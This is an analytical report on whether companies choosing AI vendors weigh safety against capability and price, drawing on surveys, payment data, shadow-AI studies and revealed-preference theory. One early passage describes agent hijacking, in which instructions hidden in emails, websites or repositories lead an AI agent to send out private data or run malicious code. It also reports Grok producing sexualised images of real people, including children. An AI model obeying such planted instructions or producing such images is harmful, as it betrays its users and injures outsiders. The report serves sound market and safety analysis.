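# Whether Capability and Price Override Safety When Companies Choose AI Vendors

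## The argument, the kinds of safety and how AI purchases are measured

Businesses that use generative AI mostly pay for access to large language models trained by a few developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A company that wants a chatbot for its customers or an assistant for its programmers must choose one or more of these vendors. In 2024 the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures asked businesses why they switched models. The most common answer in the passage that the programmer and blogger Willison (2024) quoted was security and safety, at 46%, narrowly ahead of price and performance. In the same passage, however, Menlo attributed Anthropic's gains that year to some businesses leaving OpenAI's GPT-4 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet when it became the best model on the market.

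The gap remains in two 2026 publications, which hardly mention safety. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), the firm's latest yearly report on business AI, lists "money follows capability" among its key findings. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, found that programming teams and the most capable models account for most of the AI spending visible to the payments company Ramp, and expects demand for fast, cheap models to grow as AI spreads to other work.

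Economists have names for the two kinds of evidence. A stated preference is what a buyer says it values, in a survey, an interview or a policy document. A revealed preference is what the buyer's actual choices imply it values, given the options, prices and information it had. Talk is cheap and purchases are not, so when the two disagree it is tempting to believe the purchases. That gives the following argument:

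1. Companies that buy AI say safety is a priority.
2. Their purchases follow capability and price instead.
3. Purchases show what buyers truly care about.
4. Therefore safety has little commercial value.

A developer that spends money on safety, or holds back a product for safety reasons, may hope to earn back some of the cost from customers who prefer a safer vendor. If the argument is sound, it can't expect to do so, and the money for safety has to come from somewhere else.

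The word "safety" has to mean the same thing in line 1 and line 4, though, and usually it doesn't.

### Three things called safety

Data security is the protection of the buyer's own data and systems from leaks and intrusion. Much of it depends on contract terms and engineering, such as how long the vendor keeps the text that employees type in, whether it trains future models on that text, and who holds the encryption keys. Buyers have a selfish reason to care about data security, and a lawyer can check a good part of it by reading the contract. PYMNTS's *The Best Enterprise AI System Is One CFOs Are Allowed to Use* (2026), a trade-press article about finance departments, suggests that data-retention terms can matter more than benchmark scores.

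Model behaviour is whether the model does what it is told, without errors, harmful actions or breaches of its limits. A support chatbot that invents a refund policy fails on this count, and so does an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) that is hijacked. In agent hijacking, as CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, calls it, an attacker hides instructions in an email, a website or a code repository. The agent reads them along with its ordinary material, then sends out the user's private data or runs malicious code. This harms the buyer and turns a failure of behaviour into a failure of data security, so the two kinds of safety overlap.

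Vendor safety practice is how the developer tests, contains and governs its models, including to prevent harm to people who are not its customers. In June 2026 the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own or rented computers. CAISI found that its safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of the US models used for comparison, and that they allowed help with developing cyberattacks. Neither weakness harms a firm that uses GLM-5.2 to sort invoices, and the firm can even keep the invoices on its own servers by running the model there. But a cyberattack developed with the model's help would harm its victim. Harm to people other than the company that bought the system is called external harm.

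A product can do well on one kind of safety and very badly on another. Around the turn of 2026, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company (now SpaceXAI), launched business versions of its model Grok and sold them largely on security. According to VentureBeat, xAI described every tier as compliant with SOC 2, a standard audit of how a service provider protects customer data, and promised never to train on what users typed. Large customers could add an "Enterprise Vault", which keeps their data separate from other customers' data and encrypts it with keys they control. Techzine, a trade publication, described most of these features as the minimum any business vendor has to offer, but called the Vault appealing.

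The launch coincided with a scandal over deepfakes, as EMARKETER's *Grok Business launches enterprise subscriptions amid deepfake controversy* noted. Users of the social network X had found that Grok would, on request, alter photographs of real people, including children, to undress them and put them in sexualised positions. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, says that Grok produced and X spread at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images. In a narrow sense the model did what its users asked, and the failure was that neither its training nor xAI's controls prevented this.

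A leak from the Vault would have hurt the company that paid for it, but the images hurt the people in the photographs, who had no part in the purchase. Apart from embarrassment, a bank with its files in the Vault was as well protected after the scandal as before it. Such a bank could buy Grok and consistently say in a survey that security decided its choice. A vendor could learn a fair amount from that purchase about the value of encryption keys, but almost nothing about the value of preventing harm to outsiders.

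### How companies buy AI

The simplest purchase is a seat, a fixed monthly fee for each employee with access to the product, regardless of use. Techzine reported that Grok Business cost $30 per user per month at its launch. Companies usually pay by the token for software that calls a model automatically. A token is a piece of a word, and the bill grows with the amount of text that goes into and comes out of the model, so a few people running coding agents overnight can incur a large bill.

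Companies can also get a developer's models through a cloud platform. Microsoft resells OpenAI's models, and Amazon and Google resell Anthropic's, so the charge may arrive on a cloud bill that the company was paying anyway. This muddies the accounts. Dubach, in *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue*, had to take out $11 billion of overlap between Microsoft and OpenAI, and a further $7 billion for Anthropic's sales through the other two clouds, to avoid counting the same dollars twice. (The $7 billion is his own assumption; the vendors do not disclose it.)

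A model-serving platform gives customers access to many models, often open-weight ones, through a single account. OpenRouter, which offers hundreds of models, appears most often in the data. A company with the right staff can also download an open-weight model and run it itself. It is then responsible for data security and accepts the model's behaviour largely as the developer left it, and the developer may receive no payment. Some companies instead buy a product such as a customer-service tool or a code editor, and the product's maker chooses the model.

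Companies can combine these routes freely. Using several vendors at once is called multi-homing, and it lets a company adopt a new model without dropping the old one.

### Adoption share, spend share and token share

"Market share" can mean three different percentages. Adoption share is the percentage of businesses that pay a vendor anything in a given month. Spend share is the vendor's percentage of all money spent on AI models. Token share is the vendor's percentage of all text processed by models, counted in tokens.

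Suppose a market has ten companies and three vendors. Eight of the companies pay vendor A $500 each, mostly for seats. Four pay vendor B $3,500 each for a frontier model, one of the most capable available at the time. Two pay vendor C $1,000 each for a cheap model that processes documents in bulk.

| Vendor | Total paid | Average price per million tokens | Tokens handled | Adoption share | Spend share | Token share |
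|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $4,000 | $4.00 | 1 billion | 80% | 20% | 10% |
| B | $14,000 | $14.00 | 1 billion | 40% | 70% | 10% |
| C | $2,000 | $0.25 | 8 billion | 20% | 10% | 80% |

Each vendor is the market leader by one measure and can say so truthfully. The adoption shares add up to 140% because of multi-homing.

The measures also change for different reasons. If B halves its price and every customer's usage stays the same, B's spend share drops from 70% to about 54%. If a safety failure leads one of A's customers to move nine-tenths of its work to C but keep a single seat, A's adoption share does not change. Adoption figures therefore show a backlash only among customers who leave completely.

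Real spending is more lopsided than in the example. Kharazian reports that 1% of businesses, mostly venture-backed technology, finance and technical-services firms, supply 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue. Spend share therefore largely reflects that small group's choices, while adoption share gives a dentist's office the same weight as a software company.

### Where the figures come from

Ramp sells corporate cards and bill-payment software to American businesses, and Kharazian is its lead economist. For its monthly AI Index, Ramp examines the card, invoice and bank-transfer payments of more than 85,000 firms and counts a firm as an adopter if it paid anything for an AI product that month. Using payment records has a large advantage over asking managers to remember, but Ramp notes that the records miss free tools and employees who use personal accounts for work. FRED Blog's *Which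 businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, adds that they also miss AI features inside other software. Benaich (2026) points out in *AI adoption in 2026* that a payment doesn't prove use, since a company can pay for a subscription that its staff rarely open.

Ramp's sample is also skewed. Ramp describes its customers as high-growth and tech-forward. They range from churches and dentists to Stripe and Visa, and the typical one is larger than most American firms. Coverage of the very largest companies is probably thin. When Ramp's figures were unfavorable to OpenAI in May 2026, an OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that the company's big deals "are not engagements where customers pay with a credit card". That objection is only partly right, since most of the payment volume Ramp sees comes from invoices. But the index does miss multinationals that pay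 for their AI contracts outside Ramp's system.

In June 2026 Ramp changed its method to capture more of what larger companies spend on OpenAI and Anthropic. Axios had reported April adoption of 34.4% for Anthropic and 32.3% for OpenAI. *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?*, in which Ramp introduced the new method, gives month-on-month changes that imply April figures of about 38.5% for Anthropic and 39.6% for OpenAI. The revision alone therefore moved OpenAI ahead for that month. Figures from before and after the revision are not comparable, and a lead of a point or two deserves little weight under either method.

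Ramp's spend and token shares come from a separate, smaller group, the customers who use its tool for tracking token bills. Ramp warns that this group does not represent all the AI spending it sees, though it considers the direction of the results similar. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* treats payments to model-serving platforms as a stand-in for the use of open-weight and Chinese models. The stand-in is admittedly imperfect, since these payments do not show which model the customer ran.

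Menlo Ventures estimates spend share from a survey. For the 2025 edition of its report (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025), it asked 495 AI decision-makers at US companies what share of their AI workloads ran on each model. Menlo weighted the answers by the scale of each business and checked the results against published financial figures where it could. The result approximates what companies spend on models they call from their own software. It excludes per-seat subscriptions, and Menlo does not observe any payments directly.

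Menlo is also an investor in Anthropic, as it discloses, and its estimates put Anthropic first. The rival firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which The Decoder notes is an investor in OpenAI, put OpenAI first in its own survey. The difference may reflect whom they studied rather than bias. The a16z survey covered 100 executives at very large companies, while Menlo's weighting includes start-ups that build products on top of models, and the two groups may well buy differently. VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026) puts Google first among organisations with 100 or more employees, but it counts anyone who runs AI on Google's cloud as well as users of its Gemini models. Rankings that depend this much on whom the surveyor asked, and about what, are weak evidence. Changes over time within one source are more useful, provided the method stays the same.

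OpenRouter's data are the most direct record of choice, but the hardest to connect to companies. Each request names the model that the user picked, and OpenRouter logs the tokens going in and coming out. Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), in *State of AI*, analysed more than 100 trillion of these tokens. They work for OpenRouter and a16z, and they consider the platform representative of how people use models. That is hard to accept for business purchasing, because over half of the usage came from outside the United States and creative role-play was among the most popular uses. Tully and colleagues treat OpenRouter as a gauge of start-ups and independent developers, which seems more accurate. (Menlo also has a stake in OpenRouter.) The data exclude companies' purchases made directly from a developer or through a cloud platform. OpenRouter's users also probably switch models more readily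 than the average company does, since people open accounts there to get easy access to hundreds of models.

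## What companies say they want, and who in the company says it

Payment records and token logs show what companies bought but not why. To learn why, someone has to ask the buyers, which analyst firms, investors and software companies often do. Their surveys give fair support to the argument's first claim, that companies call safety a priority, if safety means data security. They give much less evidence on whether buyers care about model behaviour or vendor safety practices, mainly because survey writers seldom ask about either.

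### Four surveys and who paid for them

Futurum's *AI Expertise Beats Price* (2025) reports the criteria that 876 decision-makers use to select AI vendors. Futurum is an analyst firm that sells research and marketing programmes to technology vendors. Expertise with AI was chosen by 52%, data handling and privacy controls by 51%, price by 45%, and expertise in regulatory compliance by only 17%. The nine published percentages add up to 358%, so respondents could evidently choose several criteria, and they chose between three and four on average. Someone who chose both expertise and price counts equally towards each, so the figures don't support Futurum's conclusion that more than half of organisations put expertise ahead of price. With 876 respondents, the one-point gap between expertise and privacy is also well within the margin of error.

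Jitterbit's *'AI Accountability' tops list of enterprise requirements for new AI tools* (2026) reports that 47% of respondents named "AI accountability" as the single most important factor in evaluating a new AI tool. Jitterbit, which sells software that it markets as accountable AI, uses the term for security, auditability and guardrails together, so it combines data security with parts of model behaviour. If Jitterbit had listed the three separately, each might have drawn about 16%, and something else might have come first. Jitterbit contrasts the 47% with the 15% of IT leaders who called budget a meaningful challenge, but that was a different question, and a company with plenty of money can still prefer the cheaper vendor. The announcement gives no sample size. It also reports that 95% of enterprises are waiting to expand their use of AI because of security concerns, which is hard to reconcile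 with its finding that companies expect to go from an average of 28 AI agents to 40 within a year.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) surveyed 100 chief information officers (CIOs, the executives in charge of a company's technology) across 15 industries and talked to more than two dozen buyers for *How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025*, a report for a16z, which invests in OpenAI. The buyers heavily emphasized security, and both security and cost had become more important relative to accuracy and reliability in choosing a model. One buyer explained that price mattered more because "for most tasks, all the models perform well enough now". In a16z's next survey, published in January 2026, 65% of large companies preferred to buy from established suppliers where they could, citing trust, integration with existing systems and simpler procurement.

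Survey answers can also leave out security entirely. *Nearly 3 in 4 enterprises say losing AI vendors would disrupt core business operations* (Flanigan, 2026) reports a survey by the software company Zapier of 542 American executives and other decision-makers whose organisations were paying at least one AI vendor. Their leading worries were the difficulty of moving data and overdependence on a single vendor, at 46% each, while 44% worried about declining service quality and 41% about sudden price rises. The published answers include no security risks, but this presumably reflects the question rather than indifference to security. Zapier, which sells software that makes it easier to swap one AI model for another, had asked about getting stuck with a vendor.

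Surveys about technology suppliers in general have produced results closer to Jitterbit's. The consultancy EY (2026) found that companies now rank security first among the attributes they want in a supplier, and AI in the supplier's own service second. The survey covered more than 1,500 firms, according to Digit.fyi. However, EY asked about telecoms and IT providers. Firms in finance, carmaking and manufacturing also ranked AI first.

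None of the criteria in these published results covers vendor safety practice or external harm. Buyers therefore had no way to indicate how much they cared about external harm, if at all.

### Why the order changes with the question

Suppose an IT director rates three criteria from 1 to 10 and gives security a 10, capability a 9 and price an 8. Nearly every criterion gets a high mark because the director doesn't have to choose between them. If the survey firm asks for a ranking instead, the director has to choose, and puts security first. Then a salesperson offers two assistants. One costs $60 per employee per month and deletes text immediately. The other costs $30, writes better code and keeps text for 30 days. The company's rules allow 30 days, so the director buys the cheaper one.

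All three answers can be honest. The ranking was about security in general, including the prospect of having none, while the purchase was about 30 days of storage. The buyer who told Wang and colleagues that most models perform well enough was reasoning similarly about capability, which still mattered but no longer separated the candidates. Survey questions about how "important" something is mix up how much it matters overall with how much it separates the candidates, and the answer depends partly on what range of vendors the respondent has in mind.

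Respondents also tend to give answers that reflect well on them, which survey researchers call social desirability bias. An executive who ranks price above protecting customer data sounds negligent. Anonymity only partly helps, because people also like to think well of themselves. How much this inflates the figures for security is unknown, since these surveys didn't compare answers with what the same respondents bought. People also misjudge what they would do, even when they aren't trying to look good. In the Zapier survey, 89% believed they could change AI vendors within four weeks, but among the two-thirds who had tried, only 42% had a smooth transition.

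A survey's sponsor can get a favorable result without falsifying anything, because it chooses the topic, the list of answers and the headline. Jitterbit found that buyers want accountability, Zapier found that they fear lock-in, and each company sells a remedy for the worry it reported. The answers may still be true, but "security came first" is a weak finding unless the reader knows which other answers were offered.

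### Choice experiments

In a choice experiment, the best-known modern form of conjoint analysis, participants can't simply rate every feature as important. The researcher describes imaginary products by a few features and a price, varies these independently, and has each participant choose between two products several times. The researcher then infers what participants value from their choices. If they will usually pay $5 more for a feature but not $10 more, their willingness to pay for it, meaning the most they would pay to have it, is somewhere between those amounts. Marketing researchers have long used the method to set prices, and according to *From Prompts to Preferences* (2026) it is also common in studies of medical treatments and of attitudes to immigration.

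There seems to be no published experiment in which companies had to trade the safety of an AI model, or of its developer's practices, against price, although such an experiment would suit the question of AI safety very well. The nearest evidence comes from consumers, from small businesses buying a specialised AI product, and from older work on IT and cloud security.

Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, gave 1,999 American users of AI assistants six choices each between two hypothetical subscription plans, with the option of taking neither. The plans differed in monthly price, whether people might read the user's conversations, whether the provider trained models on them, and whether answers contained sponsored content. Users valued keeping human reviewers out at $11.20 a month, avoiding sponsored answers at $6.46 and avoiding training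 at only $2.97. For highly sensitive tasks, the value of keeping reviewers out rose to $15.24. In these hypothetical choices, people were willing to pay for data protection, and the amount depended heavily on the type of protection. No one actually paid, so these are stated preferences. The estimates also exclude cases where people wanted neither plan.

Zou also asked for the main reason behind each choice. Price was the most common single reason at 38%, but the two data-handling reasons, human review (29%) and training (16%), total 45%. Jitterbit's "accountability" may likewise rank first because it combines several reasons.

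In the survey that accompanied the experiment, more than 80% of users were concerned about how providers use their conversations, but only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. This may be partly because they lacked information. About 60% didn't know whether their assistant trained on their conversations, and people who knew took more protective steps. Knowing was associated with twice as large a difference in those steps as one more point of concern on a five-point scale. *The impact of IoT security labelling on consumer product choice* points the same way. In its choice experiment on internet-connected devices, consumers were generally willing to pay the most for better functionality, but with two of the security labels, they would pay just as much for security.

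Averages can also hide a large indifferent group. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (Carroll, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports a choice experiment on 11 ethical principles with 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia. Privacy, fairness and transparency did best overall. Non-maleficence, which covers safety and security, was not in the leading group. Forty-seven percent of participants showed no particular preference for any principle except responsibility, and a vendor would probably gain little by advertising its ethics to them.

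The evidence on organisations is thinner. Chen (2025), in *Bridging the AI Adoption Gap*, tested the preferences of 512 owners of small and medium-sized American businesses for AI software that warns of supply-chain trouble. The packages differed in monthly fee, how early they warned of trouble, a compliance module and an option on where data are stored. Some firms cared mainly about the fee, while others valued early warning and compliance features. Chen suggests selling the software in three tiers, with data localisation in the most expensive one. The study covers a trade-off between price and something close to data security, but the product is very different from a frontier model.

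For *IT Security in the Age of Digitalization* (2018), Sonnenschein surveyed 84 company decision-makers in 2014, two-thirds of them CIOs, about six safeguards, including encryption and daily backups. The survey was a questionnaire rather than a choice experiment. For each safeguard, the managers said how they would feel if a supplier included it, how they would feel if it didn't, and how much they would invest in it, from nothing to a very high sum. The design borrows from the quality researcher Noriaki Kano, who separated features that delight customers from basic ones, such as airbags in a car. Customers reject a product that lacks a basic feature but are no more satisfied when it is there. Sonnenschein expected managers to pay nothing extra for safeguards they considered basic. The study found that managers judge the same safeguard differently and that their willingness to pay differs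 accordingly.

Pape and Stankovic (2020), in *An Insight into Decisive Factors in Cloud Provider Selection*, heard something similar from eight practitioners at German companies. Security did not necessarily decide which cloud provider they chose, but they still required every provider to guarantee it. Eight interviews prove little about companies in general, but they do describe a recognisable threshold rule, in which the buyer rejects any vendor below a minimum on safety and then picks on capability and price. A company that buys this way can truthfully call security its first requirement without ever paying extra for security above the minimum.

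### The people who answer and the people who choose

The buyer in a company is rarely one person, though this report has treated it as one so far. The chief information security officer (CISO) writes the rules on data, the CIO signs the large contracts, programmers pick the model they work with all day, and the rest of the staff can open a free chatbot in a browser. Surveys of vendor criteria usually reach the CISO and the CIO. A programmer's manager rewards finished work, while the CISO has to deal with any leak, so programmers and CISOs probably want different things.

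Security staff often don't make the final decision. In another part of the thesis, Sonnenschein interviewed seven experts, at one company and three security suppliers, and found that security specialists depend on top managers and department heads for money and staff. One was still waiting for the budget for a safeguard that had already proved effective. Another guessed that cost explained 80 to 90% of decisions against security spending. These interviews predate the AI boom, but employee demand influences AI purchases too. Many CIOs told Wang and colleagues that they had bought the business version of ChatGPT because their employees loved it. But Flanigan reports that 47% of companies have a team dedicated to evaluating and managing AI vendors.

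The most direct evidence on what employees do when nobody enforces the rules concerns "shadow AI", the use of AI tools their employer has not approved. Three surveys give figures for senior or security staff as well as for employees at large: TrustedTech's *Bosses Using Banned AI Are the Biggest Threat to Workplace Data Security*, UpGuard (2025), and a Cybernews survey reported in Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows*.

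| Survey | Sample | Employees using unapproved AI | Senior or security staff using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrustedTech | 2,001 UK and US employees, March 2026 | 48% | 65% of decision-makers, 73% of top executives |
| UpGuard | 1,020 UK and US employees; 542 security leaders in North America, Asia and Oceania, summer 2025 | about 80% | 90% of security leaders |
| Cybernews | over 1,000 US employees | 59% | 93% of executives and senior managers |

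The totals range too widely, from 48% to about 80%, for any one of them to serve as the rate. They depend partly on who took part. In TrustedTech's survey, 65% of decision-makers and 31% of the people below them used unapproved tools, and the overall figure of 48% is what those answers give if the two groups are the same size. Few companies have as many decision-makers as other staff. If one person in five were a decision-maker, the same answers would imply a rate of about 38%. UpGuard recruited the employees and security leaders it surveyed through different panels and in mostly different countries, so its data don't show that security leaders break the rules more than everyone else. Some respondents also can't say whether they use unapproved tools. Help Net Security's *Turns out the C-suite loves shadow AI* reports that about 14% of the employees in TrustedTech's survey used AI at work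 without knowing whether their employer had approved it.

TrustedTech resells Microsoft products and recommends Microsoft's assistant as the solution, while UpGuard sells security software, so both gain from alarming numbers. Social desirability bias should lower the figures, however, because respondents are admitting to something they aren't supposed to do. The high figures for senior people are therefore more believable than a high figure for "security is our priority" would be.

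Senior people often use unapproved AI tools in all three surveys, though it's less clear that they use them the most. According to Channel Dive, UpGuard found the highest overall use among middle managers and junior employees, and the highest regular use among executives. UpGuard also found that 69% of CISOs had made unapproved AI tools part of their daily work. Of all these findings, this one fits least well with the idea that the people who state a company's priorities are more careful than the people who do the buying.

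An unapproved tool is not necessarily unsafe. Employers may leave a tool off the approved list because of its price, or because the legal department hasn't reviewed it yet. The top reasons decision-makers in TrustedTech's survey gave for using unapproved tools were limited access to approved ones (29%) and the greater efficiency of unapproved ones (28%). Nearly a quarter worried that their organisation would see how often they used AI and that this could affect their careers, a concern that has little to do with safety or capability.

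*Shadow AI use surges as staff trade security for speed* (Williams, 2026) reports that the security company BlackFog asked 2,000 British and American employees more directly about the trade-off. According to TechIntelPro, 60% would accept the security risk of an unapproved tool to work faster or meet a deadline, and 69% of top executives put speed ahead of security. Some of these executives are presumably the same kind of people who tell other survey firms that security comes first.

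### One buyer or several

Among the decision-makers in TrustedTech's survey, 56% said they worried about unapproved AI in their organisation, and 65% used it themselves. These figures add up to 121%, so at least 21% must have done both. In those cases the same person said one thing and did another, so the division of labour inside companies can't explain the gap.

Even these executives aren't necessarily contradicting themselves. An executive who pastes a board paper into a personal chatbot account saves an hour, and if the text leaks, most of the harm falls on the company. The same executive may trust themselves with a tool they wouldn't trust two thousand employees to use. Shadow AI shows how individuals weigh their own deadlines against their employer's risk. Because the company hasn't bought anything, this is only indirect evidence of how it weighs capability against safety when it signs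 a contract.

For those contracts, differing aims within a company seem to explain much of the gap better. This fits both the security specialists who need other managers' money and the CIOs who buy what their staff already love. But the evidence comes from a few interviews and from surveys that rarely link answers to purchases. Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* does cover the two groups separately, with 292 executives and 492 knowledge workers. CIO Dive reports that 58% of the executives had seen an AI-related security incident or close call in the past year, while workers said they used unapproved tools to be more productive. However, Okta sells security software, and its study was about how companies govern AI agents, not how they choose vendors.

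A better test would give the same choice experiment to each company's security officer, programmers and finance chief, then record what the company bought. If security officers also chose the cheaper, less secure package, their stated priority was weak. If they rejected it and the company bought it anyway, the survey answers were sincere but came from people without the power to act on them. Researchers could also compare companies where the security officer can veto a purchase with similar companies where the officer can only advise. If the veto made no difference to which vendors the companies chose, that would be evidence against the explanation that people within a company have different aims.

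## What a purchase can and cannot show about a buyer's priorities

The argument's third line, that purchases show what buyers truly care about, is a stronger claim than the one the economist Paul Samuelson made when he introduced revealed preference in 1938, though it sounds like textbook economics. Whether it holds when companies choose AI vendors depends on facts about the buyer that aren't on an invoice.

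### Samuelson's idea and its critics

Economists in the 1930s explained purchases by utility, the satisfaction a person gets from goods, which nobody knew how to measure. Wong's *Foundations of Paul Samuelson's Revealed Preference Theory* recounts that Samuelson wanted to do without utility and thought he had succeeded in "dropping off the last vestiges of utility analysis". His theory starts from choices instead. If a shopper buys basket X when basket Y is also affordable, the shopper has revealed a preference for X over Y. Samuelson then required only that the shopper be consistent, which means the shopper must not buy Y on another day when X is still affordable.

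The philosopher Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, describes how others built on this. In 1950 Houthakker showed that a stricter consistency condition yields everything the older theory of utility implied about demand. In 1967 Afriat showed how to construct a utility function from a finite list of choices. Economists now use such functions to predict choices they haven't observed.

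*Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* describes a preference ordering in revealed preference theory as only a formal representation of choice behaviour, so the ordering does not identify a buyer's motives. A company that buys from vendor A when it could have bought from vendor B has ranked A's whole package above B's, but the purchase does not show which part of the package led to the choice.

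The economist Amartya Sen, the theory's best-known critic, argued in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973) that choice does not simply disclose preference, because people also act on rules and obligations. One of his cases is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two prisoners gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither confessed. If both stay silent out of duty, an observer who knows only their choices will get their preferences wrong. Similarly, if a purchasing officer buys only from head office's approved list, the orders reflect that list and may not reflect the officer's own preferences.

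According to Hédoin's *Sen's criticism of revealed preference theory and its 'neo-samuelsonian critique'*, later economists in Samuelson's tradition have replied that Sen's arguments do not undermine the theory. The reply has some force if a preference is just a pattern in someone's choices, as many economists use the word. But then the third line of the argument is true by definition and no longer very interesting. A survey answer about security would also not conflict with a contract with a less secure vendor, since the answer expresses an attitude and the contract is behaviour.

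A vendor deciding whether to spend money on safety needs to know what its customers believe, even though its revenue depends only on what they buy. It has to predict what they would do if its safety improved, or if they learned something new about it. Beck borrows an example from the philosopher Johanna Thoma, in which Sam eats a full spoonful of wasabi, thinking it is avocado cream. Anyone who concludes that Sam likes wasabi will make bad predictions about what he chooses to eat. A company that buys a model wrongly believing that the vendor protects its data well has made the same sort of choice.

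### When choices and interests part

Even well-informed people don't always choose what is best for them. *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) distinguishes revealed preferences from normative preferences, which represent a person's actual interests. The two are likely to differ in five circumstances: passive choice, complexity, limited experience, third-party marketing, and consequences that arrive at different times. The paper's evidence comes mostly from household finance, but much of it has a counterpart in AI purchasing.

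Passive choice has the largest measured effect. At four companies that changed how employees joined the retirement plan, 25% to 43% of new employees had enrolled after six months when they had to sign up themselves. When the company enrolled them automatically and let them opt out, the figure was 86% to 96%. Attitudes to old age are unlikely to have differed that much between the two groups. An AI assistant that is switched on by default in software a company already uses has the same advantage, so its adoption figures are weak evidence of what anyone thinks of its safety.

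When a choice is complex, people are more likely to accept the default, and they make more mistakes when they do choose. Marketing can lead them to pay more for the same thing. Beshears and colleagues note that some S&P 500 index funds charge about ten times as much as others, although the underlying product is a commodity and better customer service doesn't explain the difference in fees.

People learn mainly from their own mistakes. New credit-card holders pay four times as much in fees as experienced ones, and paying a fee makes a holder about a third less likely to pay another the next month. People learn much less from the mistakes of others. When Enron, WorldCom and Global Crossing went bankrupt, employees who had put their retirement savings into company stock lost them, but workers at other firms did little to reduce their holdings of their own employers' stock. If companies learn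 the same way, a company that has never had an AI-related leak will tend to underrate the risk, even after reading about a leak elsewhere.

A manager can sincerely favour a safeguard when asked in advance and still never install it, because the effort comes before the benefit. Suppose a safeguard takes 4 units of effort and brings 6 units of benefit one period later, and the manager counts anything in the future at half its value. Planned for next month, the safeguard looks worthwhile, since both effort and benefit are halved (−2 + 3 = 1). When next month comes, the effort counts in full (−4 + 3 = −1), and the manager puts it off again.

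Companies should make fewer of these mistakes than households do, because they employ lawyers and procurement staff to prevent them. But they may still give too little weight to later harms, since a manager who saves money on a cheaper vendor this year may have changed jobs before any data leaks.

Beshears and colleagues also think economists are wrong to ignore what people say. When they wrote, 70% of American smokers reported wanting to quit, and 41% had stopped for at least a day in the past year, which makes it hard to dismiss what they said as insincere. Cigarettes still sold well. In the argument about AI safety, the third line could likewise be false and the fourth still true, because purchases may misrepresent what buyers care about and still provide all of a vendor's revenue. The vendor's best hope would be that buyers change with experience. Beshears and colleagues give more weight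 to choices people make after long practice, and few companies have had much practice buying generative AI.

### Four conditions, applied to AI vendors

A purchase is good evidence of how much a buyer cares about safety only if the buyer had a real alternative, could observe the difference in safety, was free to choose, and bore the consequences.

A purchase shows that a buyer put capability or price ahead of safety only if the buyer could have chosen a safer model that was also good enough for the job. A programmer with an OpenRouter account can send the next request to any of hundreds of models, but that doesn't guarantee that any of them meets both conditions. Switching also takes effort, as many companies in the Zapier survey had found. If a switch costs $10,000 in staff time, a company that stays with its vendor has shown only that no rival was worth over $10,000 more to it.

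How much of the difference a buyer can observe depends on the kind of safety. Data security is the easiest to check, since much of it is in the contract. Model behaviour is harder, because serious failures are rare and trials are short. Suppose vendor X's agent does something harmful once in 10,000 tasks and vendor Y's does so three times in 10,000. A company tries each on 1,000 tasks. X gets through without a failure about 90% of the time, and Y about 74% of the time, so most trials of the more dangerous agent end with a clean record. Vendor safety practice is harder still to judge from outside. A buyer has the vendor's own publications and whatever outside evaluators such as CAISI release, and it can't inspect how a developer contains a model before launch. (Buyers' inability to see quality is also a familiar cause of market failure.)

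How freely a buyer can choose depends mostly on who inside the company makes the choice. A programmer may have only two models to pick from because the security officer has ruled out the rest. A finance department may steer teams to whatever its cloud provider resells because the company has already promised that provider a certain amount of business. A researcher who knows these rules can see their effect in the choices, but can learn little about the priorities of the person who placed the order. Employees who use shadow AI choose more freely, but they don't meet the last condition, because a leak mostly hurts their employer.

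A buyer suffers much of the harm when its own data leaks and some of it when a model misbehaves, for instance by giving the buyer's customers wrong answers. It suffers almost none of the harm to outsiders. If the bank in the Grok example knew about the deepfakes, its purchase would suggest that it wouldn't pay much to prevent harm to strangers. That is relevant to a vendor's revenue, but it isn't evidence that the harm is small.

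By these conditions, purchases are fair evidence about data security, at least where the company itself picked the vendor, and weaker evidence about model behaviour. We can learn very little from them about how buyers would respond to a vendor's poor safety practices if those practices were visible.

### Threshold and trade-off rules

Even a purchase that met all four conditions would not show how the buyer decided. The buyer may have followed a threshold rule, which excludes any vendor below a minimum level of safety. Or it may have followed a trade-off rule, under which enough capability or a low enough price can make up for any shortfall in safety.

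In 1972, the psychologist Amos Tversky gave the classic account of choosing by rejection, which he called elimination by aspects. An aspect is a feature that an option either has or lacks, and it can be a cutoff, such as a maximum price. *Error Theory for Elimination by Aspects* (Kohli and Jedidi, 2015) describes a buyer who picks an aspect at random, with more important aspects more likely to be picked, and eliminates every option that lacks it. The buyer repeats this with aspects that still separate the remaining options until one option is left. Thaler and Sunstein's *Nudge* describes a common shortcut in which people use cutoffs only to shorten the list and then weigh the finalists. A threshold rule for safety is this shortcut with a single fixed cutoff, which the buyer always applies first.

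Suppose a company is choosing among three vendors. It has estimated what each vendor would be worth to it over a year, and it trusts a safety score that runs from 0 to 100.

| Vendor | Worth to the buyer | Price | Worth minus price | Safety score | Total if each safety point is worth $600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $120,000 | $40,000 | $80,000 | 70 | $122,000 |
| B | $85,000 | $20,000 | $65,000 | 90 | $119,000 |
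| C | $115,000 | $20,000 | $95,000 | 40 | $119,000 |

A buyer that requires a minimum safety score of 60 rejects C and chooses A, which leaves it $15,000 better off than B would. A buyer that instead trades safety off against money, valuing each safety point at $600, also chooses A, by a margin of $3,000. Nobody could tell from the invoice which of the two rules a buyer had used.

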